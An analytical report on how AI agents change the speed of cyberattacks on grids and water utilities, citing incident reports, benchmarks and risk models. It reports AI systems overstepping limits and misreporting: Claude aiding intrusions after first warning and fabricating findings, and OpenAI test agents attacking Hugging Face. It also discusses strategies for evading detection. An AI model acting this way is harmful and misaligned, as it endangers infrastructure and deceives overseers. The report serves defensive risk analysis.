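Together, the two examples involved three to ten hours of AI work and at most half an hour of human work. Anthropic doesn't say whether they come from the same intrusion, or how long Claude spent on the stage between them, collecting passwords and moving through the network.

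The minutes of human work also exclude any time Claude spent waiting for a person. If Claude finished its search at 2 a.m. and nobody looked at the results until 9 a.m., waiting for approval added seven hours, even if the person then read them quickly. Removing people from the process could therefore save much more than half an hour, but Anthropic doesn't report how long Claude waited.

Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The attackers had to verify everything it claimed. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, in which no people would check the results.

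Mistakes like these might hinder an attacker more on a grid than in an office network. An attacker discovers that a password is false as soon as they try it, but one who wrongly believes that a protective relay is disabled may find out only when a fault occurs and the relay disconnects the equipment as usual.

Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's account, because the company published no technical details, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that they could compare with their own records. Anthropic could see only what the attackers did through Claude. The attackers built the software that divided up the tasks and passed them to Claude, and the 80–90% figure may not include that work or anything they did with other tools. Anthropic sells Claude to defenders and recommends AI for defence in the same report, so it has some interest in presenting AI as powerful. But it also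 chose to disclose Claude's errors, which make the product look worse.

Chemical manufacturers were among the targets, but Anthropic does not name any industrial system that the attackers reached. The attackers mostly used freely available security testing tools, which suit office networks better than substations. Anthropic's evidence suggests that some attackers later passed their access to other teams, as criminals and Volt Typhoon's partners have done.

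The campaign also had a weakness that a worm doesn't, because its attackers depended on a company that could watch what they were doing and cut them off. Over the ten days after it noticed the campaign, Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts as it identified them. An attacker who runs a downloadable model on their own computers avoids this risk, but these models are usually less capable.

### The Monterrey water utility

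A few months later, an attacker with no apparent interest in industrial systems came closer to reaching one. Between December 2025 and February 2026, somebody used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into Mexican government networks. The Israeli company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's files and asked Dragos to help with those from a water and drainage utility in Monterrey. Gambit doesn't believe a foreign government was involved, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026).

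According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to explore it. Without being told to look for industrial systems, Claude found a server that passes data between the office network and the operational technology (OT) and has a web page for monitoring and controlling industrial equipment. Claude identified the server as a possible way to reach the utility's equipment and classed it as an important target.

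Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation and compiled a list of likely passwords, some factory defaults and others specific to the utility. A program tried them on the server, but none worked. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had got into the OT network.

Claude found the server within hours after the attacker entered the office network. Dragos says this kind of search usually takes people considerably longer, but doesn't say how long. The Littleton intrusion can't serve as a comparison either, because nobody knows how long Volt Typhoon spent looking for the OT machines there.

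Claude also wrote the attacker's tools during the intrusion. The main one was a 17,000-line program, which Claude kept extending and repairing as parts of it failed. Within two days, Claude turned a basic program for controlling infected computers remotely into one fit for regular use. Dragos estimates that this reduced days or weeks of development to hours. The tools used known methods for attacking office networks, and Dragos saw nothing new in them for industrial systems.

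The attacker chose the victims, ordered the search of the network and exchanged messages with Claude throughout, and so could have redirected the attack at any time. According to Claims Journal's report on Gambit's research, Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent, but later complied and executed thousands of commands on government networks. The GPT models processed the data that came back. According to a news report quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts.

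Dragos worked from more than 350 files, most of them AI-written scripts. These are good evidence of what the attacker tried, but weaker evidence of what happened inside the victims' networks. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 compromised government organisations in addition to the utility. Xcitium's *Claude Code Mexico Breach*, a blog post by a security vendor, reports that some organisations denied being breached.

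The failed login doesn't show that AI cannot get from an office network into OT. The server required only a single password, and the utility was protected mainly because that password was not on Claude's list. This attacker was mainly stealing government data and may not have cared about getting in. An attacker who wanted to disrupt the water supply might have kept looking for another route.

After logging in, the attacker would still have had to find out what the server could command and which changes would do harm, without the description of the process that agents received in PLCBench.

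Dragos concludes that AI helps intruders who are already in an office network notice industrial systems. The company says that in its investigations it has not found attackers using autonomous AI to compromise or disrupt infrastructure. Dragos sells the kind of monitoring it recommends in the same article, so it would benefit from a more alarming conclusion.

The larger effect may be to increase the number of attackers. Dragos points out that far more attackers know how to break into office networks than know anything about industrial equipment. Many of them would previously have failed to recognise a server like the one in Monterrey. AI also helps small groups reach many victims. In February 2026, Amazon's researchers reported that a few hackers had used widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls in dozens of countries, according to Claims Journal. Two months earlier,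 the attackers in Poland had entered wind and solar farms through the farms' firewalls.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a brief independent investigation published on 26 August, METR counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, so it took at most five days to discover it. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

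### Fixed methods and choices made on the way

| Attack | What ran unaided | What people decided | Speed | Industrial systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | The whole spread | The flaw and the code, in advance | Over 90% of vulnerable computers in ten minutes | Displays lost at one nuclear plant; no control gained |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Spread and destruction | The supplier, the methods and the release, in advance | One bank's network in 45 seconds | Not built to control equipment |
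| Espionage campaign, 2025 | 80–90% of the tactical work | The targets and about four to six approvals | One to four hours to break in and start exploring, in one example | None named |
| Monterrey water utility, 2026 | Finding the industrial server and working out how to attack it | The victim and the order to explore its network | Server found within hours | Login page reached; no access gained |
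| Hugging Face, 2026 | The agents' break-in | The test the agents were taking part in | Three days | None reported |

An AI agent is slower than a worm because it has to read the result of each action before choosing the next, and it spends some of its time on ideas that don't work. But it can handle a network that nobody has described to it, as Claude did in Monterrey.

An attacker can also use the slow method first and then the fast one. At the smaller Polish heat and power plant, people spent a week exploring, and then a script disabled network equipment. If an AI agent explored and wrote the script, the preparation might take hours, and the destructive part could run about as fast as a worm. The attackers described in the US advisory of August 2026 already use AI to write scripts.

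## From control of equipment to a large blackout

The largest known power cut caused by a cyberattack, in Ukraine in 2015, affected about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. Accidents have cut power to tens of millions of people. An unstable grid can collapse within minutes or even seconds, so an attacker who destabilized one would have to do little more to cause a blackout. But grids withstand most failures, and an attacker who wanted to keep tens of millions of people without power for days would probably have to disrupt dozens of sites at about the same time.

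### Seven minutes in North America, half a minute in Spain

Grids store little electricity, so power stations must produce it at the moment customers use it. When a line fails, the power it carried shifts at once to other lines, which may overload and disconnect too. Engineers call a chain of such failures a cascade.

On 14 August 2003 a cascade blacked out parts of eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force traced it to northern Ohio. Computers at FirstEnergy, whose nuclear plant had lost its displays to the Slammer worm that January, began to fail at 14:14. From 15:05 the company lost three major transmission lines in less than an hour because trees had grown too close to them. Operators could still have brought the situation under control during that hour.

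The cascade began at 16:05:57, when another major line disconnected. For the next three minutes the grid stabilized after each new loss. Then the failures accelerated, and the cascade was practically complete about three minutes later. More than 500 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down within seven minutes. The inquiry concluded that people cannot stop a cascade once it has started.

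Spain and Portugal lost power even faster on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, gives the sequence in its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). The voltage had been varying noticeably since 10:30. At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 megawatts disconnected in southern Spain. Another 727 megawatts followed 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts one second after that. By 12:33:21, Spain had lost its alternating-current connections to France and Morocco. The trade publication Digital Substation puts the complete blackout at 12:33:29, 32 seconds after the first disconnection.

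The voltage had risen too high, and generators disconnected to prevent damage. Some of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection pushed it higher and set off more. Spain had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but staff had to switch it on by hand. At 12:32 they had connected about 58% of its capacity, and there was no time to connect the rest.

In the PLCBench tests on industrial controllers, AI agents needed at least 18 seconds per action on average. At that pace, an agent could have taken only one or two actions between the first loss and the blackout, so an attacker's speed matters mainly before a cascade starts.

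### Restarting takes hours or days

Power Peak Digest, another trade publication, reports that operators had fully restored Portugal's transmission system by 00:22 the next morning and Spain's by 04:00. Restarting a dead grid is slow because most power stations need electricity from outside to start up. Operators begin with the few that can start without it, build small working areas around them and then join these together. Some of the first attempts in 2025 failed.

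In the 2003 blackout, parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Rolling blackouts are planned cuts that move from one district to the next.

| | North America, 2003 | Spain and Portugal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs beforehand | Line failures for about an hour | Unusual voltage changes for about two hours |
| Final collapse | About seven minutes, with most failures in the last three | 32 seconds |
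| Recovery | Up to four days in parts of the US | About 12 hours in Portugal and 15½ hours in Spain |

Operators restarted both grids within days partly because automatic protection had disconnected generators and lines before they suffered severe damage. To cause a much longer blackout, an attacker would have to damage equipment that takes a long time to replace or keep interfering while operators rebuilt the grid. The attackers in Ukraine largely did neither, and staff restored power within hours.

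### Why most failures stay small

Spain's collapse began with three losses of power totalling about 2 gigawatts. Germany lost 4.2 gigawatts to suspected sabotage on 1 September 2026, but its consumers kept their supply. The amount of power lost is therefore a poor predictor of a cascade. More depends on the grid's spare capacity at the time and whether its protection systems suit the problem.

Operators keep spare capacity ready so that the grid can survive the loss of any single line or generator. After a loss, North American rules in 2003 gave them at most 30 minutes to readjust the grid so that it could survive another. In a few areas, such as some large cities, operators plan for two losses at once.

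Automatic protection works much faster than that. A protective relay can disconnect a faulty line in less than a tenth of a second. Other automatic devices cut off blocks of customers when supply falls short. These defences don't depend on anyone noticing an intruder, although an intruder may be able to tamper with them, as the attackers in Kyiv tried to do in 2016.

A grid can also split when the lines between two regions disconnect, and a region with enough generation of its own may keep running as an electrical island. Canada's Maritime Provinces and most of New England did so in 2003. After Spain's connections to France failed in 2025, the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance apart from a brief disruption in a small part of southwest France, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026).

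Disturbances also weaken with distance, and regions with many high-voltage lines absorb them better. The 2003 cascade affected an area with only about a tenth of the eastern North American grid's demand. The western grid and most of Texas run separately, with a few small links to the east, so a cascade in one of these three grids can't simply spread across the country.

These defences all have limits. Planning for a single loss works well against accidents, which rarely hit several important pieces of equipment at once, but an attacker can hit several together. Digital Substation reports that Spain's grid met the single-loss rule on the morning of the blackout. The grid's devices for cutting off customers also worked, but they could not help against excess voltage, because cutting off customers lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

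Protection can even spread a blackout. In 2003 some relays responded to unusually heavy flows as if they were faults and disconnected healthy lines. The inquiry's modelling suggests that a different automatic defence, which northeast Ohio lacked, might have reduced or prevented the later overloads by cutting off enough customers early on.

An attacker can't count on such weaknesses, because the state of a grid changes from hour to hour. Opening the same breakers might cause a local outage in April and a cascade during a heatwave. An attacker who already has access can wait until the grid is under strain, but defenders may find them first.

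Experts disagree about whether newer grids are harder to black out. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2025) argues that spreading generation over many solar panels and batteries can help because attackers have to disrupt far more targets. A US energy official quoted in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) thinks that a growing grid gives attackers more places to attack. Both can be right, since the wind and solar farms in Poland were easy to break into, but losing control of 30 of them cut off no customers.

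### What a 100-billion-dollar attack would take

Matthew van der Merwe's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, published in July 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, considers whether AI could help someone cause $100 billion in economic damage by attacking the US grid. He estimates that about 100 million people would have to lose power for around a week to cause that much damage. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

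If all 225,000 customers who lost power in the 2015 attack in Ukraine had been without it for the full six hours, the total would have been about 1.35 million customer-hours. A week without power for 100 million people is 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as much. One customer is often a household of several people, which makes the true ratio somewhat lower, but many Ukrainian customers got their power back sooner, which raises it.

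The cost is plausible too. GovAI's figures work out at $1,000 per person, or about $140 a day. The 2003 blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion, which is $80 to $200 for each of the 50 million people affected. The daily costs are similar if the average person affected in 2003 lost power for about a day. The comparison is rough because it ignores inflation and divides US costs by a total that includes people in Canada.

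GovAI examines two ways to cause such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, so that operators could not restore power until they had repaired or replaced it. Attackers could also trigger a cascade and then sustain the blackout. The accidents of 2003 and 2025 show that sustaining it would take a lot of work, because operators start rebuilding the grid at once.

According to GovAI, neither route depends on one especially hard technical step, so an AI company could not rule out the scenario by checking that its model lacks a particular skill. GovAI thinks the main constraint is the operational capacity to coordinate different capabilities in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

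### Coordinating the attacks

An attacker who can take over one substation in a day can't necessarily take over 100 substations in 100 days. The substations may belong to different companies and use different equipment, and the attacker has to keep earlier footholds hidden while working on later ones. The attacker also has to understand how the sites affect one another and decide when to strike each of them, which is work that can't be copied from site to site.

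Attackers are much more likely to go undetected if they need to hold their sites only briefly, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose they need 100 sites, and each site has a 1% chance per week of discovering the intrusion. If they have to hold all 100 for ten weeks, the chance that no site discovers it is about one in 23,000. If they hold them for only a day, the chance is about 87%. A faster attacker would probably be easier to detect at each site, but the daily risk of discovery would have to be about 70 times higher to cancel the advantage of speed.

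The calculation also assumes that the whole attack ends once one company discovers it, which is true only if that company warns the others and they act in time. The Littleton utility learned of its intruders from the FBI, which had already identified about 200 victims of the same group.

AI could make coordination easier by supplying many capable agents at once. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so large numbers of agents can already work on the same target. But they attacked one company, and nothing comparable has happened across dozens of utilities. Reliability is another obstacle, because the best model in PLCBench succeeded in 79% of its runs on single controllers. At that rate, it would fail at about 21 of 100 sites. Attackers could compensate by breaking into more sites than they need, but this would increase their risk of discovery.

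### Ten billion dollars

GovAI considers attacks causing $10 billion in damage "qualitatively easier" and thinks they may be more useful for setting capability thresholds. AI companies use these thresholds to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

The 2003 blackout suggests why the smaller attack might be easier. It cost up to $10 billion, although nobody was trying to prolong it. Attackers who triggered a cascade of that size could cause damage on that scale even if operators restarted the grid as usual. They would not need to damage equipment widely or keep obstructing repairs. At about $140 per person per day, $10 billion corresponds to roughly 70 million people without power for a day, or ten million for a week.

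Even this would be about 1,000 times the disruption in Ukraine in 2015. The attackers would still need to cause a cascading failure, which no cyberattack is known to have done. In *Lights Out*, an article in The Cyber Defense Review, Johansmeyer (2025) calls a large-scale attack on the US grid extremely difficult and doubts that the risk matches the fear.

### Who could do it, and who would want to

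GovAI thinks the most capable states may already have the capacity for a $100 billion attack. They appear reluctant to use it outside an active conflict because the victim might retaliate or the conflict might escalate, so it is unclear how making the attack easier for them would affect the risk. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, said in Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that the United States would respond to a direct attack, and not necessarily only in cyberspace. The experts Axios consulted tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack.

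Less skilled attackers may have less to lose, but they would need much more help from AI. GovAI expects that an AI system able to provide that help would probably create more serious dangers in other fields. It therefore concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly grid-specific safeguards. This conclusion concerns the thresholds AI companies should set, and grid operators still have reason to worry about smaller attacks. GovAI finds the large scenario useful for understanding those attacks.

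Deterrence also depends on the victim knowing whom to blame. In the best-known insurance scenario for a US grid attack, investigators never find out.

### Lloyd's scenario of 2015

*Business Blackout* (Lloyd's, 2015) describes an imaginary attack that leaves 93 million people in 15 US states and Washington DC without power. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, commissioned the scenario from the University of Cambridge to find out what insurers might have to pay. The report presents the scenario as improbable but technologically possible, and not as a prediction.

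An unidentified group hires a small team of programmers, who spend months researching the electricity industry before they write malware for the control rooms of power stations. The malware then lies dormant for several months while another team watches for signs that anyone has noticed it. Within the first 90 days, the attackers learn which generators they could damage. Preparing for the day of the attack could take many more months.

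The attackers get into more than 100 sites, but protective relays make the attack unworkable at 57% of the control rooms. They can still reach more than 70 generators, and they destroy or damage 50 of them in quick succession. They strike in July, when demand is high, partly because the risk of discovery grows the longer the malware stays in place. By then, a few companies have noticed unusual traffic, but they take it for a fault or a supplier's maintenance connection and don't tell one another.

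Lloyd's assumes that operators restore half of the power within three days, while some areas wait up to two weeks. It estimates that this would cost the US economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. The lower figure is about $2,600 per person, well over twice GovAI's $1,000, for an outage of roughly similar length. Such estimates depend heavily on what they include, and Lloyd's counts damaged equipment and disrupted supply chains as well as lost sales. A blackout somewhat smaller than GovAI's might therefore cost $100 billion by Lloyd's method.

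The two organisations agree more closely on the number of targets. In the Lloyd's scenario, the team has to enter more than 100 sites to damage 50 generators, which is within GovAI's range of dozens to hundreds. But coordination is easier in the scenario than GovAI suggests, because a small hired team manages it with one piece of malware and the companies fail to share their warnings. In a real attack, the malware would have to work with many owners' equipment. Industroyer, the malware used in Kyiv in 2016, needed a separate module for each type of grid communication.

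### Estimating the risk from utilities upward

Attacks on single large utilities fall in scale between the Ukraine attack (225,000 customers) and these scenarios (around 100 million people). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of how AI might change the damage from different kinds of cyberattack. One model covers a medium-sized utility, and another covers a large grid target with about a million customers.

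Each model multiplies four factors:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The researchers first estimated these factors for attackers who use little or no AI. They then estimated how each factor would change as AI systems scored higher on two tests of general hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench. Because every estimate was uncertain, they ran the calculation many times with different plausible values. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time increased the estimated damage. No single factor explained the increase across the models, and AI did not consistently help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones.

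Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the models, and language models playing experts estimated it for the rest. Where the researchers could compare the two sets of estimates, the language models tended to predict a smaller increase in damage. The choice of tests also weakens the utility models. An AI system can be good at breaking into ordinary software and still struggle to communicate with an unfamiliar industrial controller, as many of the agents in PLCBench did.

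### How long each scenario allows for preparation

| | Targets | Outage | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, $100 billion attack | Dozens to hundreds | About 100 million people for roughly a week | Not stated in the summary, which describes the limit as operational capacity |
| Lloyd's | More than 100 sites entered, 50 generators damaged | 93 million people, half of the power back in three days and the rest in up to two weeks | Many months, probably more than a year |
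| Murray and colleagues, large grid target | One large grid target | About a million customers | Not one of the four factors |

Only the Lloyd's report sets out a timetable, and the Cambridge researchers chose it to make a plausible story. It is no better evidence of how long a real attack would take than the timetable of a grid exercise. Some of the time in it is deliberate waiting, when the attackers leave the malware alone to make sure nobody has found it.

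In the models by Murray and colleagues, preparation time can matter indirectly, by changing how many attempts an attacker makes each year. A criminal group that prepares twice as fast might attack twice as often, but a state that fears retaliation might not attack at all, however quickly it could prepare.

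## Which delays machine speed removes and which remain

An AI system can probably do in hours or days much of the work that takes skilled attackers weeks. But it can't make a tank fill faster, and it has to wait if the only way in depends on an employee logging in. The time it would save in an attack on a grid depends on how much of human attackers' time is spent working rather than waiting, and investigators can rarely tell the two apart.

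### The cases side by side

The table below includes one non-industrial attack because unusually precise times are available for its AI agents working against real victims. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in the investment firm a16z's newsletter, describes how a single operator set a few hundred agents to attack print-management software at the end of August 2026. The agents took under four hours to get from an empty workspace to their first break-in. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

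| Case | Starting access | Time to control | Time to effect | Defenders present | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | None | Unknown; about nine months at most if the March emails let the attackers in | Unknown, probably short | Operators, with little monitoring of the control network | People operated the breakers |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | None | Between about one month and almost a year | Unknown, probably short | Operators | Malware sent preset commands |
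| Ukraine, October 2022 | None | Unknown; possibly about a month from the first trace to SCADA access | Unknown, probably short | Not described | People used the victim's own software |
| Littleton, 2023 | None | Not gained in about nine months | No effect | A small utility's staff, who learned of the intrusion from the FBI | People |
| Smaller Polish heat and power plant, December 2025 | A wind farm the attackers had already broken into | 11 days at most | About 90 minutes at most | Plant staff | People, with some scripts |
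| CISA test published in 2024 | None | Not gained in about three months | Not tested | Security staff | People |
| Monterrey, January 2026 | None | Not gained | No effect | Not described | AI, directed by a person |
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Access to the network | Not published | Not published | None | Autonomous |
| PLCBench, August 2026 | Network access to the controller | About half an hour per run, including the effect and failed runs | Included in the run | None | Autonomous |
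| Booz Allen's laboratory, 2026 | Boundaries of each part of the network | Just over 16 minutes to the control zone, in one run | Not given | Automatic security tools | AI, with human approval of some steps |
| Print-management software, August 2026 | None | No industrial equipment; under four hours to the first break-in | Not applicable | Not described | AI agents, with one operator |

The shortest times come from tests in which an AI started close to the equipment and nobody tried to remove it, while the longest come from people who started outside a real company. Nine months is more than 20,000 times as long as 16 minutes, but most of that ratio reflects the different starting points, so it isn't an estimate of how much AI speeds up an attack.

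Even the 16 minutes may include time spent waiting for human approval. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that the models needed approval before exploiting any weakness, as well as before moving equipment. Neither InfoCom nor Help Net Security explains whether the timing included these waits.

The table omits several cases because nobody has published a timeline for them. They include the outage in Caracas in January 2026, in which a cyberattack reportedly played a part, and the four-day shutdown of a British power station that July. The attacks on American water utilities have known dates, but public accounts don't show how long the attackers needed at any one site.

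### Thinking and typing

AI saves the most time on reading, writing code and choosing the next step. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* describes a test in which Anthropic's models studied 18 security fixes for the Firefox browser to work out how to attack computers that had not installed them. Claude Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws, the first after 12 minutes. It turned eight into working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in less than an hour.

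By comparison, Mandiant found in 2020 that 16 of 25 flaws went unexploited for at least a month. This comparison exaggerates the gain in speed, because the delay can include time when no attacker was trying to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's second test is better evidence that AI can do difficult work quickly. Working without the Windows source code, Mythos Preview found 18 of 21 flaws in under six hours for about $2,200.

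AI can also remove the delays when attack software waits for a person. In November 2026, Google reported finding a system that compared website software before and after security fixes, wrote attacks and launched them around the clock without anyone's approval. Google's researchers said it was the first time they had seen attackers use AI to find flaws and break in "without a human in the loop", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. The system attacked websites, where one method works on many targets, so this case shows little about how AI would attack a control centre.

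Much of the time AI has saved attackers so far has probably been in preparation. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to prepare, for example by writing malware, and only 6.5% had used it to move through a network they had broken into. Faster preparation lets an attacker start sooner but doesn't shorten the time to control.

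The balance may be changing, since attackers' use of AI shifted during that year from getting into networks to working inside them. But the figures cover only attackers whom Anthropic caught and could study in detail, so they would not include an attacker who runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

### Learning an unfamiliar process

AI can also speed up the study of industrial equipment, though most of the evidence comes from laboratories. Help Net Security reports that in one Booz Allen test, a model without engineering documents identified a protective relay from its network traffic and marked it as safety-critical. In another, a model changed the wrong version of an operator's screen, detected that the change had no effect, and found the version in use. Someone new to the system might have taken much longer to find that mistake.

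Real attackers often fail at this stage. Help Net Security's summary of a Kaspersky review describes ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants. Its author finished the part that spreads through USB drives but not the part meant to interfere with water treatment. A bug also made the malware delete itself. An AI model could probably have found the bug in minutes. Finishing the part meant to interfere with treatment would have required knowledge of how the plants work, which a model might have supplied in general terms but not for a particular plant.

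A utility's own records are the best source for the details of its grid, such as which breakers supply which district. An AI can read them in minutes, but an attacker has to find them first, and some may exist only on paper. Other information takes time to observe. An attacker who wants to know how operators run a substation during a winter peak may have to wait for winter or find last year's data.

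Attackers can give an AI more computing time to work on a hard problem, but the returns diminish. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of the office and industrial ranges, found that performance rose with the logarithm of the computing used, so each tenfold increase adds roughly the same amount of progress. If an attempt that uses 100 million tokens lasts about 21 hours, as estimated earlier, one that uses a billion would last about nine days. Running several agents at once could shorten that, if they can divide the problem between them.

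### Waiting for access or an opportunity

Attackers also wait for things they can't control, such as an employee opening an email or a supplier connecting to a control network. CISA's testers spent several weeks hoping that an administrator would connect an infected workstation to a more sensitive network. Faster software would not have shortened the wait. It could have used the time to look for other routes, but there may not have been any.

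An attacker who needs a flaw in a particular program can use AI to search for one instead of waiting for somebody to publish it. In October 2026, a researcher using AI took one week to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind most websites. The flaws had gone unnoticed for more than ten years. According to The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*, the same analysis would traditionally have taken a specialised team months.

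Suppose attackers spend 40 days of a 180-day campaign working and 140 waiting, and an AI does the work ten times faster. The campaign would still take 144 days if all the waiting is necessary, but only 4 if none of it is.

| | Days of work | Days of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original campaign | 40 | 140 | 180 |
| Work ten times faster, all waiting necessary | 4 | 140 | 144 |
| Work ten times faster, half the waiting optional | 4 | 70 | 74 |
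| Work ten times faster, all waiting optional | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If all the waiting is necessary, the AI shortens the campaign by only a fifth, and even an infinitely fast AI would need 140 days. If the attackers waited only because they chose to, the campaign could shrink to four days. The public record of the Ukrainian attacks doesn't show which row fits them best. In October 2022 the attackers may have had their finished tool for 17 days before using it, and they may have spent some of the earlier months waiting too.

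An attacker who doesn't care which utility they hit can try many at once instead of waiting for an opening at one. Suppose an AI attacks 200 utilities, and each attack independently has a 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. But the expected number of successes is only two, and the chance of five or more is about 5%.

Such a campaign would probably give an attacker control of at least one utility, but it would be a poor way to cause a national blackout, even if coordinating the attacks were easy. Any of the other 198 or so utilities could also notice an attempt and warn the rest.

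Many utilities use the same suppliers, so they aren't fully independent. According to SANS, attackers who compromise one supplier can gain leverage over dozens of operators. In the extreme case, all 200 utilities depend on one supplier, and the attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into it. The expected number of successes is still two, but the attacker now has a 1% chance of compromising all 200 utilities and a 99% chance of compromising none. Shared suppliers therefore make it less likely that an attacker compromises only a few utilities and more likely that it compromises a very large number.

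### Avoiding detection

Intruders often work slowly so that they don't stand out. An AI can work slowly too, and it costs little to leave it running. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Harry Thomas of Frenos, who said that AI "doesn't have the problem with patience" and could map an industrial network quietly without the time limits that people face. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin said that agents can already explore a network without necessarily setting off alerts, though neither he nor Thomas gave detection rates.

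A fast attack leaves less time for discovery but may be easier to notice. Suppose defenders take 240 hours on average to detect an intruder. If the chance of detection is the same in every hour, detection time follows an exponential distribution, and the probability that an attack lasting *t* hours finishes undetected is e^(−*t*/240).

A four-hour attack would finish undetected about 98% of the time. If working that fast made enough noise for defenders to detect intruders 50 times faster, the average detection time would fall to 4.8 hours and the chance of finishing undetected to about 43%. A 40-hour attack without the extra noise would go undetected about 85% of the time, so this attacker would do better to work slowly. In general, speed helps an attacker avoid detection only if it shortens the attack by a larger factor than it shortens the time to detection.

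Real detection times don't follow this formula exactly. In the SANS survey, organisations detected about half of their incidents within a day but took more than six months to detect a few. Attackers may therefore be more likely to be detected in the first hours than a constant chance of detection implies. Detection also doesn't stop an attack unless somebody acts on it, and one organisation in CISA's 2026 tests dismissed the alerts it received.

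### Physical response and chosen dates

Faster computing does not change how fast machinery reacts. A turbine, for example, may keep running for a while after its controllers stop. But an AI could choose the quickest way to cause harm, or start several slow processes at once.

Physical delays affect repairs even more. When an intruder destroyed the compressors of an Israeli food producer's refrigeration system in 2026, engineers needed most of a week to rebuild it, Help Net Security reports. The replacement compressors did not match the old ones, so the engineers had to rework the whole system. An AI might have helped with the redesign, but could not have delivered or installed the parts.

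Attackers may also be ready long before they strike. An expert quoted by Fox News said that hackers set up access in advance and that "when the political situation calls for it, that's when the trigger gets pulled". Kevin Mandia, the founder of Mandiant, told Axios that he expects a major attack to hit a few chosen targets, because an attacker would not want to use up its best tools on everything.

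AI can't speed up an attack whose date depends on politics, but it may let attackers start preparing later. A government that needs a year to prepare has to break in long before it knows whether it will want to attack, and then keep its access hidden. If an AI could do the same work in a week, the government could wait until a crisis began before breaking in. Defenders would have less time to find the intruders, and a utility that looked for them in peacetime might find nothing because nobody had broken in yet.

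A government planning a military operation would take a risk by relying on an AI attack it had not prepared, because the AI might fail at the one utility that mattered. States will therefore probably keep breaking into their most important targets early, and might use AI to add others at short notice.

### What slows an attacker

Separating the office network from the OT network forces an intruder to find a way across. Barriers slowed the AI models in Booz Allen's tests but often didn't stop them. Such a delay is useful mainly if somebody notices the attempt before the AI gets through.

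Some barriers work even when defenders react slowly. A one-way gateway blocks commands from entering the control network, however skilled the attacker, who then needs another route, such as a laptop that a contractor brings to a substation. Exceptions also weaken the separation between networks. In Booz Allen's laboratory, one server had open connections to every PLC the models had identified.

Defenders can use a delay to detect an attacker if they monitor the right systems. SANS describes teams that watched for tampering with their controllers but missed attacks on the systems that operators use to see and manage the process. Automatic responses could keep pace with an AI attacker, but a false alarm that disconnects a control server may itself disrupt the grid. Utilities can use automatic responses more safely in the office network, where disconnecting a laptop doesn't affect the electricity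 supply.

Manual operation limits what an attacker can do remotely, and it let staff in Ukraine restore power without relying on the computers. But crews have to travel to each site, so it works better for a few outages than for hundreds.

Varied equipment makes attackers learn more and write more tools. AI weakens this protection by making both easier. The American agencies that warned about attacks on controllers in August 2026 wrote that AI also helps attackers add new methods and adapt to defences (Help Net Security's *US agencies warn of AI-powered attacks on Siemens industrial controllers* (2026)). Variety still stops one tool from working everywhere, but it also requires defenders to maintain more kinds of equipment and keep more kinds of spare parts.

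### What slows defenders

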